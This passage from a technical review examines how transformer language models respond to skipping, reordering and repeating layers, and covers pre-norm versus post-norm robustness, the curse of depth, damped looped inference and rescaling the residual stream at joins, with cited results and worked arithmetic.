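The median doesn't show how much the results differed between tasks. Performance fell most steeply on the school math problems of GSM8K and the science questions of ARC. It fell less on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. In the parallel run, GSM8K was the only benchmark on which performance didn't decline gradually. In one example, the altered model correctly set up the calculation for the cost of three pairs of shorts at $16.50 each but gave the product as 50.50 instead of 49.50.

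Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than tasks that need only a general sense of the text. That is plausible, since a calculation may need one layer's result before the next can start. Test format could also explain part of the difference. GSM8K requires a long written solution, and one wrong token can make the answer wrong. If surgery made 2% of tokens wrong, a 50-token solution would be free of errors only 36% of the time, while a multiple-choice question requires only that the right option still scores highest. But ARC is also multiple-choice and its scores fell steeply, so format can't explain the whole difference.

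Perplexity and common-sense questions alone are therefore too lenient a test of a modified model. It can do almost as well as before on both and still have lost much of its ability to do arithmetic.

### Pre-norm models differ widely

Sun and colleagues repeated their runs on Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Mistral behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia was less robust, especially to reordering of its layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the same Pythia model tolerates the deletion of almost any single layer, so single deletions are a weak test of robustness. All three models are pre-norm and have 32 layers, so neither normalization placement nor depth explains the difference.

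Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel within each layer and uses LayerNorm, while Llama 2 and Mistral run them one after the other and use RMSNorm. The models also differ in training data. No experiment has separated these causes. Lad and colleagues had the same problem when they found GPT-2 more robust than Pythia. They suggest that training GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, encouraged redundancy, and they also point out that its layers are smaller. GPT-2 XL (48 layers) has about 31 million parameters per layer, embeddings included, and Pythia 1.4B (24 layers) has about 58 million, so deleting a layer removes roughly twice as much from Pythia. Layer size can't explain why Llama 2 7B does better than Pythia 6.9B, because their layers are similar in size.

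Training settings matter even when the design is almost constant. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained pre-norm models with 1.2 billion parameters and calculated a permutation score for each. They swapped every possible pair of layers, near or far apart, and averaged the relative change in loss:

P(i, j) = |loss − loss after swapping i and j| / loss

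A score of 0.5 means that an average swap changes the loss by half. The score was 0.41 without weight decay and 0.52 with a weight decay of 0.1. In another comparison, it rose from 0.51 to 0.63 when all attention heads in a layer shared one set of keys and values. Training choices can therefore change the average damage from a swap by about a quarter. In both comparisons, the less tolerant model also had the lower perplexity, though only slightly in the second. This isn't a general rule, because a weight decay of 3.0 lowered the score to 0.07 but left the model having learned almost nothing (perplexity 773), so a swap could do little further damage.

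### BERT-Large and the effect of fine-tuning

The *Painters* study suggests that pre-norm is not necessary for tolerance. Sun and colleagues skipped, reversed, shuffled and parallelized the middle layers of both Llama 2 and BERT-Large, a post-norm model with 24 layers, and both models' scores declined gradually.

But BERT had an advantage because the standard procedure for GLUE, the set of language tasks on which Sun and colleagues tested it, includes fine-tuning. This let the altered model adapt its weights to the new layer order before the test. Fine-tuning also affected the results in a separate experiment, in which they skipped some layers of Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned it on ARC for one pass through the training set. It slowed the decline in accuracy when they had skipped fewer than 30% of the layers, but made the results worse when they had skipped more.

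The scores are also on different scales. Those for BERT are plain averages, not rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. A model that falls from 80% to 65% on a task with two equally likely answers keeps 81% of its raw score but only half of its advantage over guessing. For the same damage, a curve of raw scores therefore looks flatter than a curve of normalized scores.

To remove the main confound, Sun and colleagues also tested BERT with its weights frozen, training only an added output layer. In the appendix, they plot these results and discuss only one variant, which runs the middle layers in parallel and feeds their average back into them several times. That variant sometimes beat the intact model, whether or not BERT's weights were frozen. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-norm states become useless as soon as the layers run in a way the model wasn't trained for.

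Even the frozen test is easier than surgery on a language model, because the new output layer learns from the altered states and can compensate for a consistent shift, rotation or change of scale in them. After surgery, a language model's final matrix stays unchanged. A GLUE task also needs only a label or a single score, not a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The frozen runs show that useful information survives in BERT's altered states, but not that the original weights could still have used it.

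### A matched pair of models

The best control is to train two models that differ only in where they normalize. Li, Yin and Liu (2024) did this in *Mix-LN* with a 12-layer Llama-style model of 130 million parameters, using RMSNorm and the same 2.2 billion training tokens for both versions. The perplexities were nearly equal, 26.8 for pre-norm and 27.0 for post-norm, so any difference in how well the models tolerate layer removal isn't the result of one version failing to train. Li and colleagues removed one layer at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on ARC-Easy after supervised fine-tuning. They ran similar removals on two public models, testing BERT-Large on SQuAD, a reading test, and Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a broad exam.

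| Model | Placement | Little loss without | Large loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130M, 12 layers | Post-norm | Any of the first eight layers | Any of the last three |
| 130M, 12 layers | Pre-norm | Most layers after the first | The first layer |
| BERT-Large, 24 layers | Post-norm | Early layers | Later layers |
| Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | Pre-norm | Layers 20 to 30 | Early layers |

Pre-norm and post-norm models both have many expendable layers, but these are mostly late in pre-norm models and early in post-norm ones. Removing either of two early layers from BERT-Large, a post-norm model, slightly improved its score. In the matched pair, the pre-norm model had more expendable layers, which gives some support to the usual claim that pre-norm models tolerate layer removal better. But a test that removed only early layers would suggest the opposite.

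The proposed reason is that early post-norm layers may learn little during training, because the gradient shrinks before it reaches them. Passing backwards through a normalization scales the gradient by about 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the coordinates being normalized. In a post-norm model, every normalization lies on the main path, so these factors multiply. If σ were √2 at every sublayer, as it is when the update is as long as the normalized stream, 16 sublayers would shrink the gradient by a factor of 256. This estimate ignores the gradient that flows through the sublayers themselves. In a pre-norm model, the main path has no normalization between layers, so the early layers still receive a sizeable gradient. Li and colleagues confirmed this pattern by measuring the gradients at the start of training.

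They also measured the angle between the states before and after each layer. It was smallest for the early layers in the post-norm version and for the late layers in the pre-norm version. The early layers of a trained post-norm model therefore don't fit the equal-length assumption, under which skipping any post-norm layer turns the next layer's input by 60°. Their updates must be much shorter than the residual stream vector or point mostly in the same direction.

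The comparison has weaknesses. Even the 250-million-parameter pre-norm model scored only 40% on ARC-Easy, where guessing gives about 25%, so it had few points to lose and a negligible drop means less than it would in a strong model. One matched pair is also not enough to support the claim that pre-norm is the root cause of ineffective deep layers. Lad and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT-style models kept most of their performance without their final layers, which conflicts with the BERT-Large result unless fine-tuning or the choice of task explains the difference. Li and colleagues only removed layers, so the matched pair provides no evidence about reordering them in post-norm models.

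### The curse of depth

The late layers of pre-norm models may be easy to remove because they do very little. Wenfang Sun and colleagues called this the curse of depth in their 2025 paper, *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. Muhtar and colleagues summarize the argument as follows. The residual stream of a pre-norm model grows until it is much larger than the updates from individual layers, so a late layer passes its input on almost unchanged. On this account, the layer is safe to move because it would do little in any position. Normalization allowed the stream to grow during training, but it doesn't protect the layer when it is moved.

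The argument can be stated with derivatives. If the stream entering a pre-norm sublayer changes slightly, the stream leaving it changes by

I + J_f · J_norm

times as much, where I is the identity matrix and the two J terms are the derivatives of the sublayer and its normalization. J_norm is roughly proportional to 1/σ. If σ is 20 times larger at the top of the stack than at the bottom and the weights are comparable, the second term is 20 times smaller there, and the layer acts almost like the identity.

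The curse of depth occurs only when layer updates grow more slowly than the residual stream, so norm growth alone doesn't make a layer ineffective. Updates lag in this way in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, but much less in Qwen 3.

Muhtar and colleagues tested the account on pre-norm models of the same width but different depths. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as useful if this raised the loss by more than 10%.

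| Layers | Parameters | Perplexity | Useful layers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 13.72 | 12 | 100% |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13.65 | 13 | 81% |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 13.53 | 15 | 63% |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 13.47 | 18 | 56% |

The paper's text says 75% of the layers in the 12-layer model are useful, which contradicts the count of 12 useful layers. With either figure, the share of useful layers falls with depth. The number of useful layers still rises, so the added layers aren't all wasted.

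The permutation score also falls with depth, which Muhtar and colleagues interpret as growing redundancy. Part of that fall may come from averaging over all pairs of layers. In a model with N layers, the first layer is in 2/N of the pairs, or 17% for 12 layers and 6% for 32. Swaps that involve the first layer tend to be catastrophic, so a deeper model has a lower average score even if its middle layers are no more interchangeable. But paired layers are also farther apart on average in deeper models, which should raise the score. Leaving out the first and last layers and comparing only pairs at equal distances would give a cleaner result. The causal score, a related measure of how much skipping a layer changes the updates of later ones, includes a factor of 1/√N, so it would fall by 39% between 12 and 32 layers even if the average effect of a skip stayed the same.

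The *Mix-LN* paper, the curse-of-depth paper and the study by Muhtar and colleagues share an author, Shiwei Liu, so they aren't fully independent confirmations.

### Idle layers and interchangeable layers

The *Painters* experiments directly test how far inactivity in the middle layers explains the effects of layer surgery. In Llama 2 7B, skipping a wide stretch of these layers hurt performance substantially, and running them in reverse or random order worked clearly better than skipping them. If the layers did almost nothing, skipping them would have done little harm, and restoring them in the wrong order would have helped little. They therefore contribute something useful even when they receive states they never received in training.

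This doesn't refute the curse of depth. The altered stretches were centred on the middle, so they included layers from the first half, which nobody claims are idle. Llama 2 7B could well have both active layers that tolerate a new order and a group of nearly idle ones around layers 20 to 30. Skipping a stretch in one run and reversing it in another can distinguish these cases in any model. If both leave the loss almost unchanged, the layers are probably idle on that text. If reversing does much less damage than skipping, they are active but not very sensitive to order. If reversing is as bad as skipping or worse, their order matters.

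Layer-removal results for SiameseNorm, the design with one normalized and one unnormalized stream, are consistent with the idle-layer account. Li and colleagues skipped single layers in a 1.3-billion-parameter SiameseNorm model and its pre-norm counterpart, then measured the loss on web text. Skipping a layer consistently raised the loss more in SiameseNorm, which was also the better model when intact. They conclude that its layers contribute more. In the normalized stream, the state can't outgrow the updates, so late layers keep their influence.

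A larger loss could also mean that the design is more fragile. Removing a layer from a stream with repeated normalization changes the weight of everything written before it, and SiameseNorm relies mainly on that stream. At the output, the normalized stream had an average learned weight of 1.05, compared with 0.42 for the other stream, and its top prediction matched the model's 42.6% of the time, compared with 16.2%. Reversing the order of layers would help show whether the larger loss comes from useful layers or a fragile stack, but Li and colleagues report only deletions. Their experiment also omits plain post-norm, which failed to train at the learning rate they used for this comparison.

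### How a removal rescales what remains

Altering layers also changes the length by which later normalizations divide the stream. In a pre-norm model, removing one update changes the length of the final sum, so the final normalization makes all the remaining contributions larger or smaller.

Suppose everything except layer 4's update adds up to a vector of length 9, and the update has length 2. If the cosine between them is 0.5, the full sum has length 10.1. Without layer 4 the length is 9, so after normalization every other contribution is 13% larger than before. If the rest of the stream contributed 6 to the score of the correct token and layer 4 contributed 1, the score falls from 7 to 6.8, not to 6. At a right angle, the increase would be only 2%. If the update opposed the stream with a cosine of −0.3, removing it would lengthen the stream, and the remaining contributions would shrink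 by 4%. (This keeps the other updates fixed, though in practice they change as well.)

Rushing and Nanda described this effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). Self-repair means that a model partly compensates for a missing component without retraining. They removed single attention heads and identified the changed scale of the final normalization as one of the causes. Another cause is that later parts of the model that normally suppress the head's output have less to suppress when the head is gone.

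The rescaling restores less of the correct token's lead than of its score, because it scales up the scores of wrong tokens too. In the example with a cosine of 0.5, suppose a competing token received 5 from the rest of the stream and nothing from layer 4. In the intact model, the correct token leads by 2 points. After the removal, the scores are about 6.8 and 5.6, a lead of 1.1. Without rescaling, the lead would have been 1, so the normalization recovered about a tenth of the lost lead but three quarters of the lost score.

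The same rescaling happens at the input of every later sublayer in a pre-norm model. In a post-norm model, the next normalization restores the stream's length, so only the proportions of its contents stay changed.

One extra run measures the contribution of the final normalization in a pre-norm model. In this run, the altered model uses each token's divisor from the intact model instead of its own. If the loss barely changes, the rescaling was unimportant, and any compensation came from the later layers.

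## Repeating layers and limiting the size of the added update

Repeating a block of layers keeps everything the trained model computes and adds more computation. It creates only one new join, where the block's last layer feeds into its first. The risk is that the total update from several passes may change the residual stream far more than the block did in training.

### What a second pass adds

Suppose a stream h with a norm of 100 enters a block, and the block adds an update u with a norm of 30 at a cosine of 0.3 to h. The squared norm becomes 100² + 2 · 100 · 30 · 0.3 + 30² = 12,700, so the stream leaves with a norm of 112.7. If a second pass adds the same update, the next layer receives h + 2u instead of h + u. The norm is then 131.1, which is 16% larger than the next layer normally receives, and the stream points about 11° away from its usual direction.

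| Full-size passes | Norm after the block | Angle to the expected state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (block skipped) | 100 | 15° |
| 1 | 112.7 | 0° |
| 2 | 131.1 | 11° |
| 3 | 153.3 | 19° |
| 4 | 177.8 | 25° |
| 6 | 230.7 | 33° |

In this example, one extra pass changes the stream's direction slightly less than skipping the block would, and two extra passes change it more. Only the change in direction affects the output of a pre-norm layer above the block, but the stream's extra length makes every later update smaller relative to the stream, by 14% after two passes and by about half after six.

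Halving each of the two updates avoids both problems. The sum is then h + ½u + ½u = h + u, which returns the norm to 112.7 and restores the direction.

All of this assumes that the update barely changes between passes. It will change somewhat, because the second pass starts from a state that the first has rotated by 15°, or by 8° if the first update was half-sized. It also has to change for the loop to be useful. If the update didn't change at all, two half-sized passes would reproduce the unaltered model and waste the extra computation, so any gain has to come from the part that changes. If the second update differs from the first by a fifth of its length, two half-sized passes end at most 1.5° from the unaltered output, while two full passes end 9° to 14° from it.

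### Copies of one middle layer

Sun and colleagues replaced a stretch of middle layers with copies of the centre layer, which is layer 16 in Llama 2 7B. Scores quickly fell to the level of random guessing, a worse result than for any of their other variants. Skipping the stretch removes the same layers but did less harm, so adding the copies was worse than leaving them out.

Sun and colleagues compared the hidden states of the skipping and repeating versions with about five layers affected. After skipping, the cosine similarities between layers followed the pattern of the full model. With repetition, the states drifted further apart at each copy, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. They conclude that repeating a layer pushes the state out of the representation that the middle layers share. Given the table above, this drift would be expected from a layer that keeps adding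 a similar update.

This test overstates the harm of ordinary repetition because it also removes all the other layers in the stretch. But repeating layers of Llama 2 7B two or three times still lowered its score.

Repeating layers did help when each pass added only a small update. Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers in parallel, averaged the results and fed the average back into the same layers. Three passes clearly beat one, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, except when nearly the whole stack ran in parallel. This fits the arithmetic, since averaging M updates divides each by M, and it takes M passes to add each in full. Looping didn't help in only one case, when the group had a single layer. Averaging then left the update at full size, and the model ran its centre layer three times.

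### The damped loop

In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a block of consecutive middle layers several times in released models from seven families. They left the weights unchanged and deliberately used small steps.

They justify the method by comparing a layer to a step of Euler's method, a way of approximating a curve by following its current slope for a short distance. A pre-norm layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is its update. That is one Euler step of length 1 along the curve whose slope at x is F(x), and the same holds for a block of layers. On this reading, the block carries the stream from time 0 to time 1, and the layers above it have only ever received states from time 1. Running the block K times at full size carries the stream to time K. Running it K times with steps of length 1/K ends at time 1:

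x ← x + (g(x) − x)/K

Here g(x) is the output of the whole block, so g(x) − x is its update.

They also mix the result with the output of a single ordinary pass, which they call the anchor. The final state is β times the anchor plus (1 − β) times the result of the K small steps. With K = 2 and β = ½, this comes to

x + ¾u₁ + ¼u₂

where u₁ is the block's usual update and u₂ is the update it computes after half a step. The weights always add up to one. In the example above, with a second update that differs by a fifth, the anchor halves the deviation from the unaltered output to about 0.8°. The complete loop takes K passes through the block:

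```
once = block(x)                      # the anchor
y = x + (once - x) / K
for _ in range(K - 1):
    y = y + (block(y) - y) / K
x = beta * once + (1 - beta) * y
```

Damping made a large difference when there were many passes. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, six full-size passes reduced the average score on 16 tasks by 17.7 points, to 37.9%. The damped loop stayed stable up to 24 passes. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, four full-size passes lowered the average score by 10.2 points and raised the perplexity on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, from about 13 to 1,054.

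Damping a loop can stabilize it without making the network better than the original. In a tiny demonstration network, Chen and colleagues measured an error of 0.015 without a loop, 2.88 with two full passes and 0.36 with two passes damped to half size. Damping reduced the error eightfold, but it was still 24 times that of the unaltered network.

They then varied the width of the block in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers, always with two half-sized passes:

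| Layers in the loop | Change in the 16-task average (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 | −27.73 |

Damping limits the total update but not how much the update changes between passes. A wider block moves the stream further, so on the second pass its first layer receives a state less like its usual input, which may explain the losses with blocks of six or more layers. The differences between blocks of one to four layers mean little, since Chen and colleagues warn that this set of tasks is unreliable for claims about differences smaller than one point. Four layers also beat three in Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but not in the smallest Qwen3 model.

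The best results came from multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro, from 57.1% to 59.8%, and 2.01 points on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 stayed within 0.3 points of the original score, and six got worse.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts, and a repeated block can send a token to different experts on each pass. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend repeating each layer in place before moving to the next. On ARC-Challenge, this changed the result for Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, from −1.45 to +0.51 points. But on OpenBookQA, it changed the result for Qwen1.5-MoE from +1.00 to −1.40 points. The largest gain they report for that model, 2.30 points on ARC-Challenge, came from repeating the whole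 block.

*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (Berghaus, Zela and colleagues, 2026) applied the same damped update to a different kind of model and found no gain. The model, Von, is an encoder with 395 million parameters that chooses among fixed answers. Without any training for the loop, four passes lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 91.7% on familiar tasks and from 76.4% to 73.6% on unfamiliar decision tasks. Accuracy on longer reasoning problems stayed at about 71%. The looped block covered nine of 28 layers, though, and looping blocks of six and twelve layers also did harm in Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

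### Averaging the passes

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, limited the change in another way. They first ran blocks of Gemma 2 2B three times with full-size updates, trying every possible start and end layer. On WinoGrande, every loop scored below the unaltered model's 68.75%, and some fell almost to chance. Gemma 2's output norms don't prevent this, because a second update of the right length is still added to the first.

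They then kept every pass at full size but mixed its output with earlier states before going on. The uniform version averages the outputs of all passes so far. The moving average mixes the newest output with the first pass's output in a fixed proportion. The third version, auto-alignment, gives more weight to outputs whose dot product with the first pass's output is larger.

If the update stays the same, these averages allow a larger total than the damped loop does. After two passes, the uniform average is the mean of h + u and h + 2u, which is h + 1.5u, about 6° from the expected state in the opening example. After K passes, the stream contains

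1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

times the normal update, or 1.83 times after three passes and 2.45 times after six. The moving average has a ceiling. If it gives the first pass a weight of η, the total approaches 1/η updates, or two for η = ½. Chen and colleagues tested a uniform-averaging loop with the same sum and found that it broke down from six passes on, while their damped loop, whose total stays at one, did not.

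With blocks chosen on WinoGrande, uniform averaging changed the scores of three models as follows, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | +0.78 | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| ARC-Easy | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.59 | +0.34 | −0.09 |
| GSM8K | +0.98 | +0.06 | not reported |
| HellaSwag | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| MMLU | +0.56 | +0.25 | −0.55 |

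Lys and colleagues attribute the less regular results of Llama 3 8B to its pre-norm design. Gemma's more consistent signs fit that explanation, but every difference in the table is smaller than the reported margin of error for individual scores, and the models differ in much more than normalization. These results are at most a hint that output norms make repetition safer.

### Size or closeness to the trained output

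Damping keeps the stream at its usual norm and close to the output of a single pass. Holding the norm fixed while letting the total update grow can show which of these effects matters. Chen and colleagues did this in Qwen3-1.7B-Base by rescaling the state to a fixed norm after each pass. The table sorts their results by total step, the number of passes times the fraction of the update added in each pass. The last column compares them with the unlooped model, which scored 55.6%.

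| Passes | Step per pass | Total step | Change in the 16-task average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.3 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | −6.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | −6.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −12.5 |

The norm was under control in every row, but the damage still grew with the total step, so controlling scale is not enough. Chen and colleagues conclude that the repeated passes also diverge in direction. At a total of 2.0, four passes did more harm than two, so the number of passes seems to matter as well.

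The test is imperfect because rescaling can itself do harm. A model that repeated each layer in place, with two half-sized steps and a fixed norm, scored 1.5 points below the unlooped model, although the total step was only 1. Shrinking the stream between passes also gives the next update more relative weight, so the update changes the state's direction more.

A control by Lys and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced the loop's change with random noise of the same size. On Gemma 2 2B, the noise lowered no score by more than half a point, so a change that small is nearly harmless even when it contains nothing useful. Staying close to the single-pass output explains why a regularized loop is safe, but not why it would improve a model. The only relevant evidence on that question is the small advantage of real passes over noise.

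Results with higher-order solvers count against the Euler reading, which attributes the improvement to smaller steps following the curve more accurately. If that were the reason, more accurate methods should do better still. But the three higher-order solvers that Chen and colleagues tried on the same block all scored 0.65 to 0.92 points below the damped loop, slightly below the unlooped model. The researchers concede that the block doesn't behave like a smooth curve in practice. A simpler objection is that the layers above the block were trained on the output of one full step, not the exact endpoint of the curve, so a better approximation of that endpoint isn't necessarily a better input.

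Scale can matter in other settings. Berghaus and colleagues found that running Von past time 1 hurt its spatial reasoning largely because the norm kept growing. However, they measured this with one random seed, in a version of Von trained with its loop.

Two extra runs would separate the explanations more directly. In the first, the layers above the block receive the state after two full passes, scaled down to the norm it had after one. In the second, they receive the state after one pass, scaled up to the norm it would have after two. The second run should do more harm if damping works by limiting the norm, and the first should do more harm if damping works by preserving direction.

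### Full-size repeats that helped

Some full-size repeats have improved models. Ng ran seven consecutive middle layers of a Qwen2-72B model twice without changing any weights, and the resulting model, RYS-XLarge, reached the top of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024. Eyal and colleagues (2025) duplicated only attention sublayers, and duplicating early ones once or twice often improved scores.

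Full-size repeats sometimes work, perhaps because the update is small relative to the stream. If the update in the opening example had a norm of 10 instead of 30, a second full pass would turn the stream by only 5°. Seven layers are 9% of Qwen2-72B's 80 layers, so their combined update could well be small, but seven layers are 19% of Qwen3-8B's stack. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) ran seven layers of Qwen3-8B twice at full size, and its accuracy on the competition problems of MATH-500 fell from 76.3% to 54.0%. Repeating the same layers with damping caused no such loss. The explanation is still a conjecture because nobody has published the update norms of both blocks, but one run of each unaltered model would be enough to test it.

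Chen and colleagues give conflicting evidence on whether a single extra full-size pass is harmful. They describe full-size repetition as harmful almost everywhere and report that performance declines steadily as the number of passes grows. But one of their tables lists a gain of 0.51 points for two full-size passes through four layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, nearly the same as the 0.55 for two half-size passes. If that number is right, damping matters little at two passes and becomes essential only with more.

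The two successful experiments with undamped repetition had different results for single layers. Ng found that repeating one layer didn't help and that only repeating whole blocks did, which he took as a sign that several layers work together as a unit. Eyal and colleagues got their gains from repeating individual attention sublayers. Both results can be true because an attention sublayer is only part of a layer, and the ones they repeated were near the bottom of the stack rather than in the middle. For whole middle layers, the other evidence is closer to Ng's finding. The three passes through Llama 2 7B's centre layer brought no gain, and damped repetition of one layer in Qwen3-1.7B-Base brought a gain of only 0.18 points.

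### Choosing the block

Three groups independently found the best blocks near the middle of the stack. Chen and colleagues put the centre of the best block at 45% to 60% of the depth in most models, and Lys and colleagues found their blocks between 40% and 60%. Sukthanker and Cameron arrived at 47% in 26 searches that used no benchmark answers. The range of usable positions is wider than this. In Qwen3-4B-Base, 13 of the 16 four-layer blocks that Chen and colleagues tried improved the average score.

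Repeating layers near the bottom of the stack can be harmful even with damping. Sukthanker and Cameron moved a damped seven-layer loop through Qwen3-8B and found that it destroyed the model whenever it began in one of the first seven layers, but improved the scores when it began slightly higher. Each of the harmful blocks contains layer 7, which writes this model's massive activation. This fits the idea that repeating a step-up layer is harmful, though the blocks share other early layers too. In the 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5, where massive activations are much weaker, their search chose an eight-layer block at the start of the stack.

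The best score from a search over many blocks will partly reflect luck. If 20 configurations have no effect and each measured change has an independent random error of one point, the best will appear to gain about 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when two blocks that gained about 0.9 and 1.3 points on their 16 tasks lost 1.4 and 1.2 points on MMLU, so they discarded both.

Their account of the selection is inconsistent. The main text describes one fixed recipe that isn't tuned for individual models or benchmarks, but an appendix describes a search over about 720 combinations of configuration, model and benchmark. The results table lists the best configuration for each case, and these configurations differ in their blocks and numbers of passes. The gain of 2.01 points on GPQA is nine of 448 questions, which a search could easily produce by chance. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000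 questions, so its gain of 2.64 points is much harder to attribute to sampling error.

Even that gain depends on which state is used to compute the keys and values that the model stores for each earlier token while generating text. Using the state before the loop gave the gain of 2.64 points, using the state after the loop gave a gain of 1.00, and storing nothing lowered the score by 8.86. Using the state before the loop keeps the stored keys and values close to those of the unaltered model. On MBPP, a programming test, the state after the loop worked slightly better.

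Chen and colleagues also ran a cleaner test on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, choosing the block before they scored anything. The main table shows gains of 0.19 to 1.14 points on eight accuracy benchmarks, with an average of 0.5. The appendix reports a loss of 1.51 points on the hardest GPQA questions, and no improvement on at least seven of the 19 tasks with either of the two methods they had chosen. A realistic expectation for a loop without a search is therefore a gain of about half a point on favourable tasks.

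Ng selected his block using small sets of questions that differed from the leaderboard's benchmarks, which makes luck a less likely explanation for his result. Lys and colleagues chose their block on WinoGrande and used it for all other tasks, so only their WinoGrande gains benefit directly from the search.

Perplexity doesn't require benchmark answers, but it can mislead in another way. A search by Sukthanker and Cameron found a loop that lowered the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B by 17.1%. The model was overconfident, and the loop merely spread its probabilities more evenly. Raising the sampling temperature, which divides all the scores before the softmax by a constant, lowered the unaltered model's perplexity by 27.4%. Comparing each version at its own best temperature removed the false gain. The looped model's perplexity was then 12.2% worse than the unaltered model's, and its accuracy on MATH-500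 was 59.2% instead of 68.2%.

### Two tests for a gain

Repeating m of a model's N layers once also multiplies the computation per token by (N + m)/N. Chen and colleagues measured a slowdown of 21.6% for three passes through four of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They found no measurable slowdown when they repeated the layers only while the model processed the prompt, but they timed this on GSM8K, where generating the answer takes most of the time. In a multiple-choice test, the model only processes the prompt, so the full increase in computation applies.

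Sukthanker and Cameron propose two tests. The equal-parameter test compares the looped model with the same model without the loop, after identical training. If the loop is added without training, the unlooped model is the original model. The equal-compute test compares the looped model with the best use of the unlooped model that takes no more inference compute, such as allowing longer answers. This test can also include a larger unlooped model within the same compute limit. A loop is worthwhile only if the looped model does better in both tests, so a loop that fails the first doesn't have to be put through the second.

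Both models must also use the same rules for generating text. Small reasoning models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens, and looping layers may raise the score merely by helping them finish. A rule that ends the reasoning shortly before the limit can also help them finish, without the extra computation. If only one model uses this rule, the difference in scores partly reflects the rule's effect.

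Applying a damped loop to Qwen3-8B without training added 25% overhead per token. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K (p = 0.06) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500 (p = 0.74), so neither gain was significant. The loop may still have an effect, since the GSM8K result is borderline and the best configuration from a wider search significantly improved both GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. But that configuration made generation about 1.8 times slower. The unaltered Qwen3-14B was faster and scored higher on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, though not on GSM8K.

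The results at other model sizes give little reason to expect more improvement. At 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, most changes were small and not significant. The 32-billion-parameter model improved on all six tasks, by 0.4 to 1.7 points, but the evaluation took 2.9 times as long. Even among the models that Sukthanker and Cameron trained with their loops, only the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, passed both tests.

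Alternatives to looping often improve accuracy more for the resources they use. On MATH-500, looping Qwen3-8B added less than one point at 1.7 times the running time, while majority voting over several sampled answers added four to five points. Switching to Qwen3-14B gained about as much, but that model needs more memory for its weights. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore recommend looping a released model only when the limit is memory for the weights rather than time.

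## Rescaling or normalizing the state at a join

Three simple methods can correct the size of a state at a join. The first multiplies the whole state by a constant, the second scales only the moved layer's update, and the third inserts a normalization. None is meant to change the incoming state's direction, but they affect the layers above differently.

When the GPT-2 XL layer moved from position 35 to position 10, the shorter stream raised the layer's relative update size from 6% to 18%. Multiplying both of its sublayer updates by one third restores the 6% and leaves the other layers unchanged. Multiplying the incoming state by three has the same effect on this layer, but the stream's norm then stays three times too large, so every later update is a third of its training size relative to the stream. Dividing the state by three after the layer removes this side effect and makes the two methods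 identical, because (3x + u)/3 = x + u/3, where x is the incoming state and u is the layer's total update.

After a skip, the residual stream has too small a norm for every layer above the join, so it makes sense to scale up the state once at the join and not undo the scaling later. For a moved layer, it is better to scale the layer's update, as the damped loop also does on each pass.

An inserted RMSNorm with all gains set to one gives every token's state a norm of √d, or 40 in GPT-2 XL, regardless of the norm the next layer received in training. Its output therefore has to be rescaled to restore the trained norm. The RMSNorm also removes the differences in norm between tokens, which multiplying every state by the same constant would preserve. Unequal gains would also change the state's direction.

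### Why a longer state weakens every later update

In a pure pre-norm model with a final normalization, multiplying the state by c has exactly the same effect on the output as dividing every later update by c, apart from ε. To prove this, let h be the state at the join and let f₁, f₂, … be the sublayers above it. After the multiplication, the stream starts at y₀ = ch and continues as

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(Norm(yᵢ₋₁))

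Now define zᵢ = yᵢ/c, so that z₀ = h. Since yᵢ₋₁ is just c times zᵢ₋₁, both give the same result after normalization. Dividing the equation by c gives

zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + (1/c) · fᵢ(Norm(zᵢ₋₁))

This is the stream of a model that starts from the original h and adds each later update at 1/c of its size. The two streams differ only by the factor c at every depth, and the final normalization removes that factor, so both models make the same predictions. The proof also works when the factor differs between tokens, because attention takes only normalized states as input.

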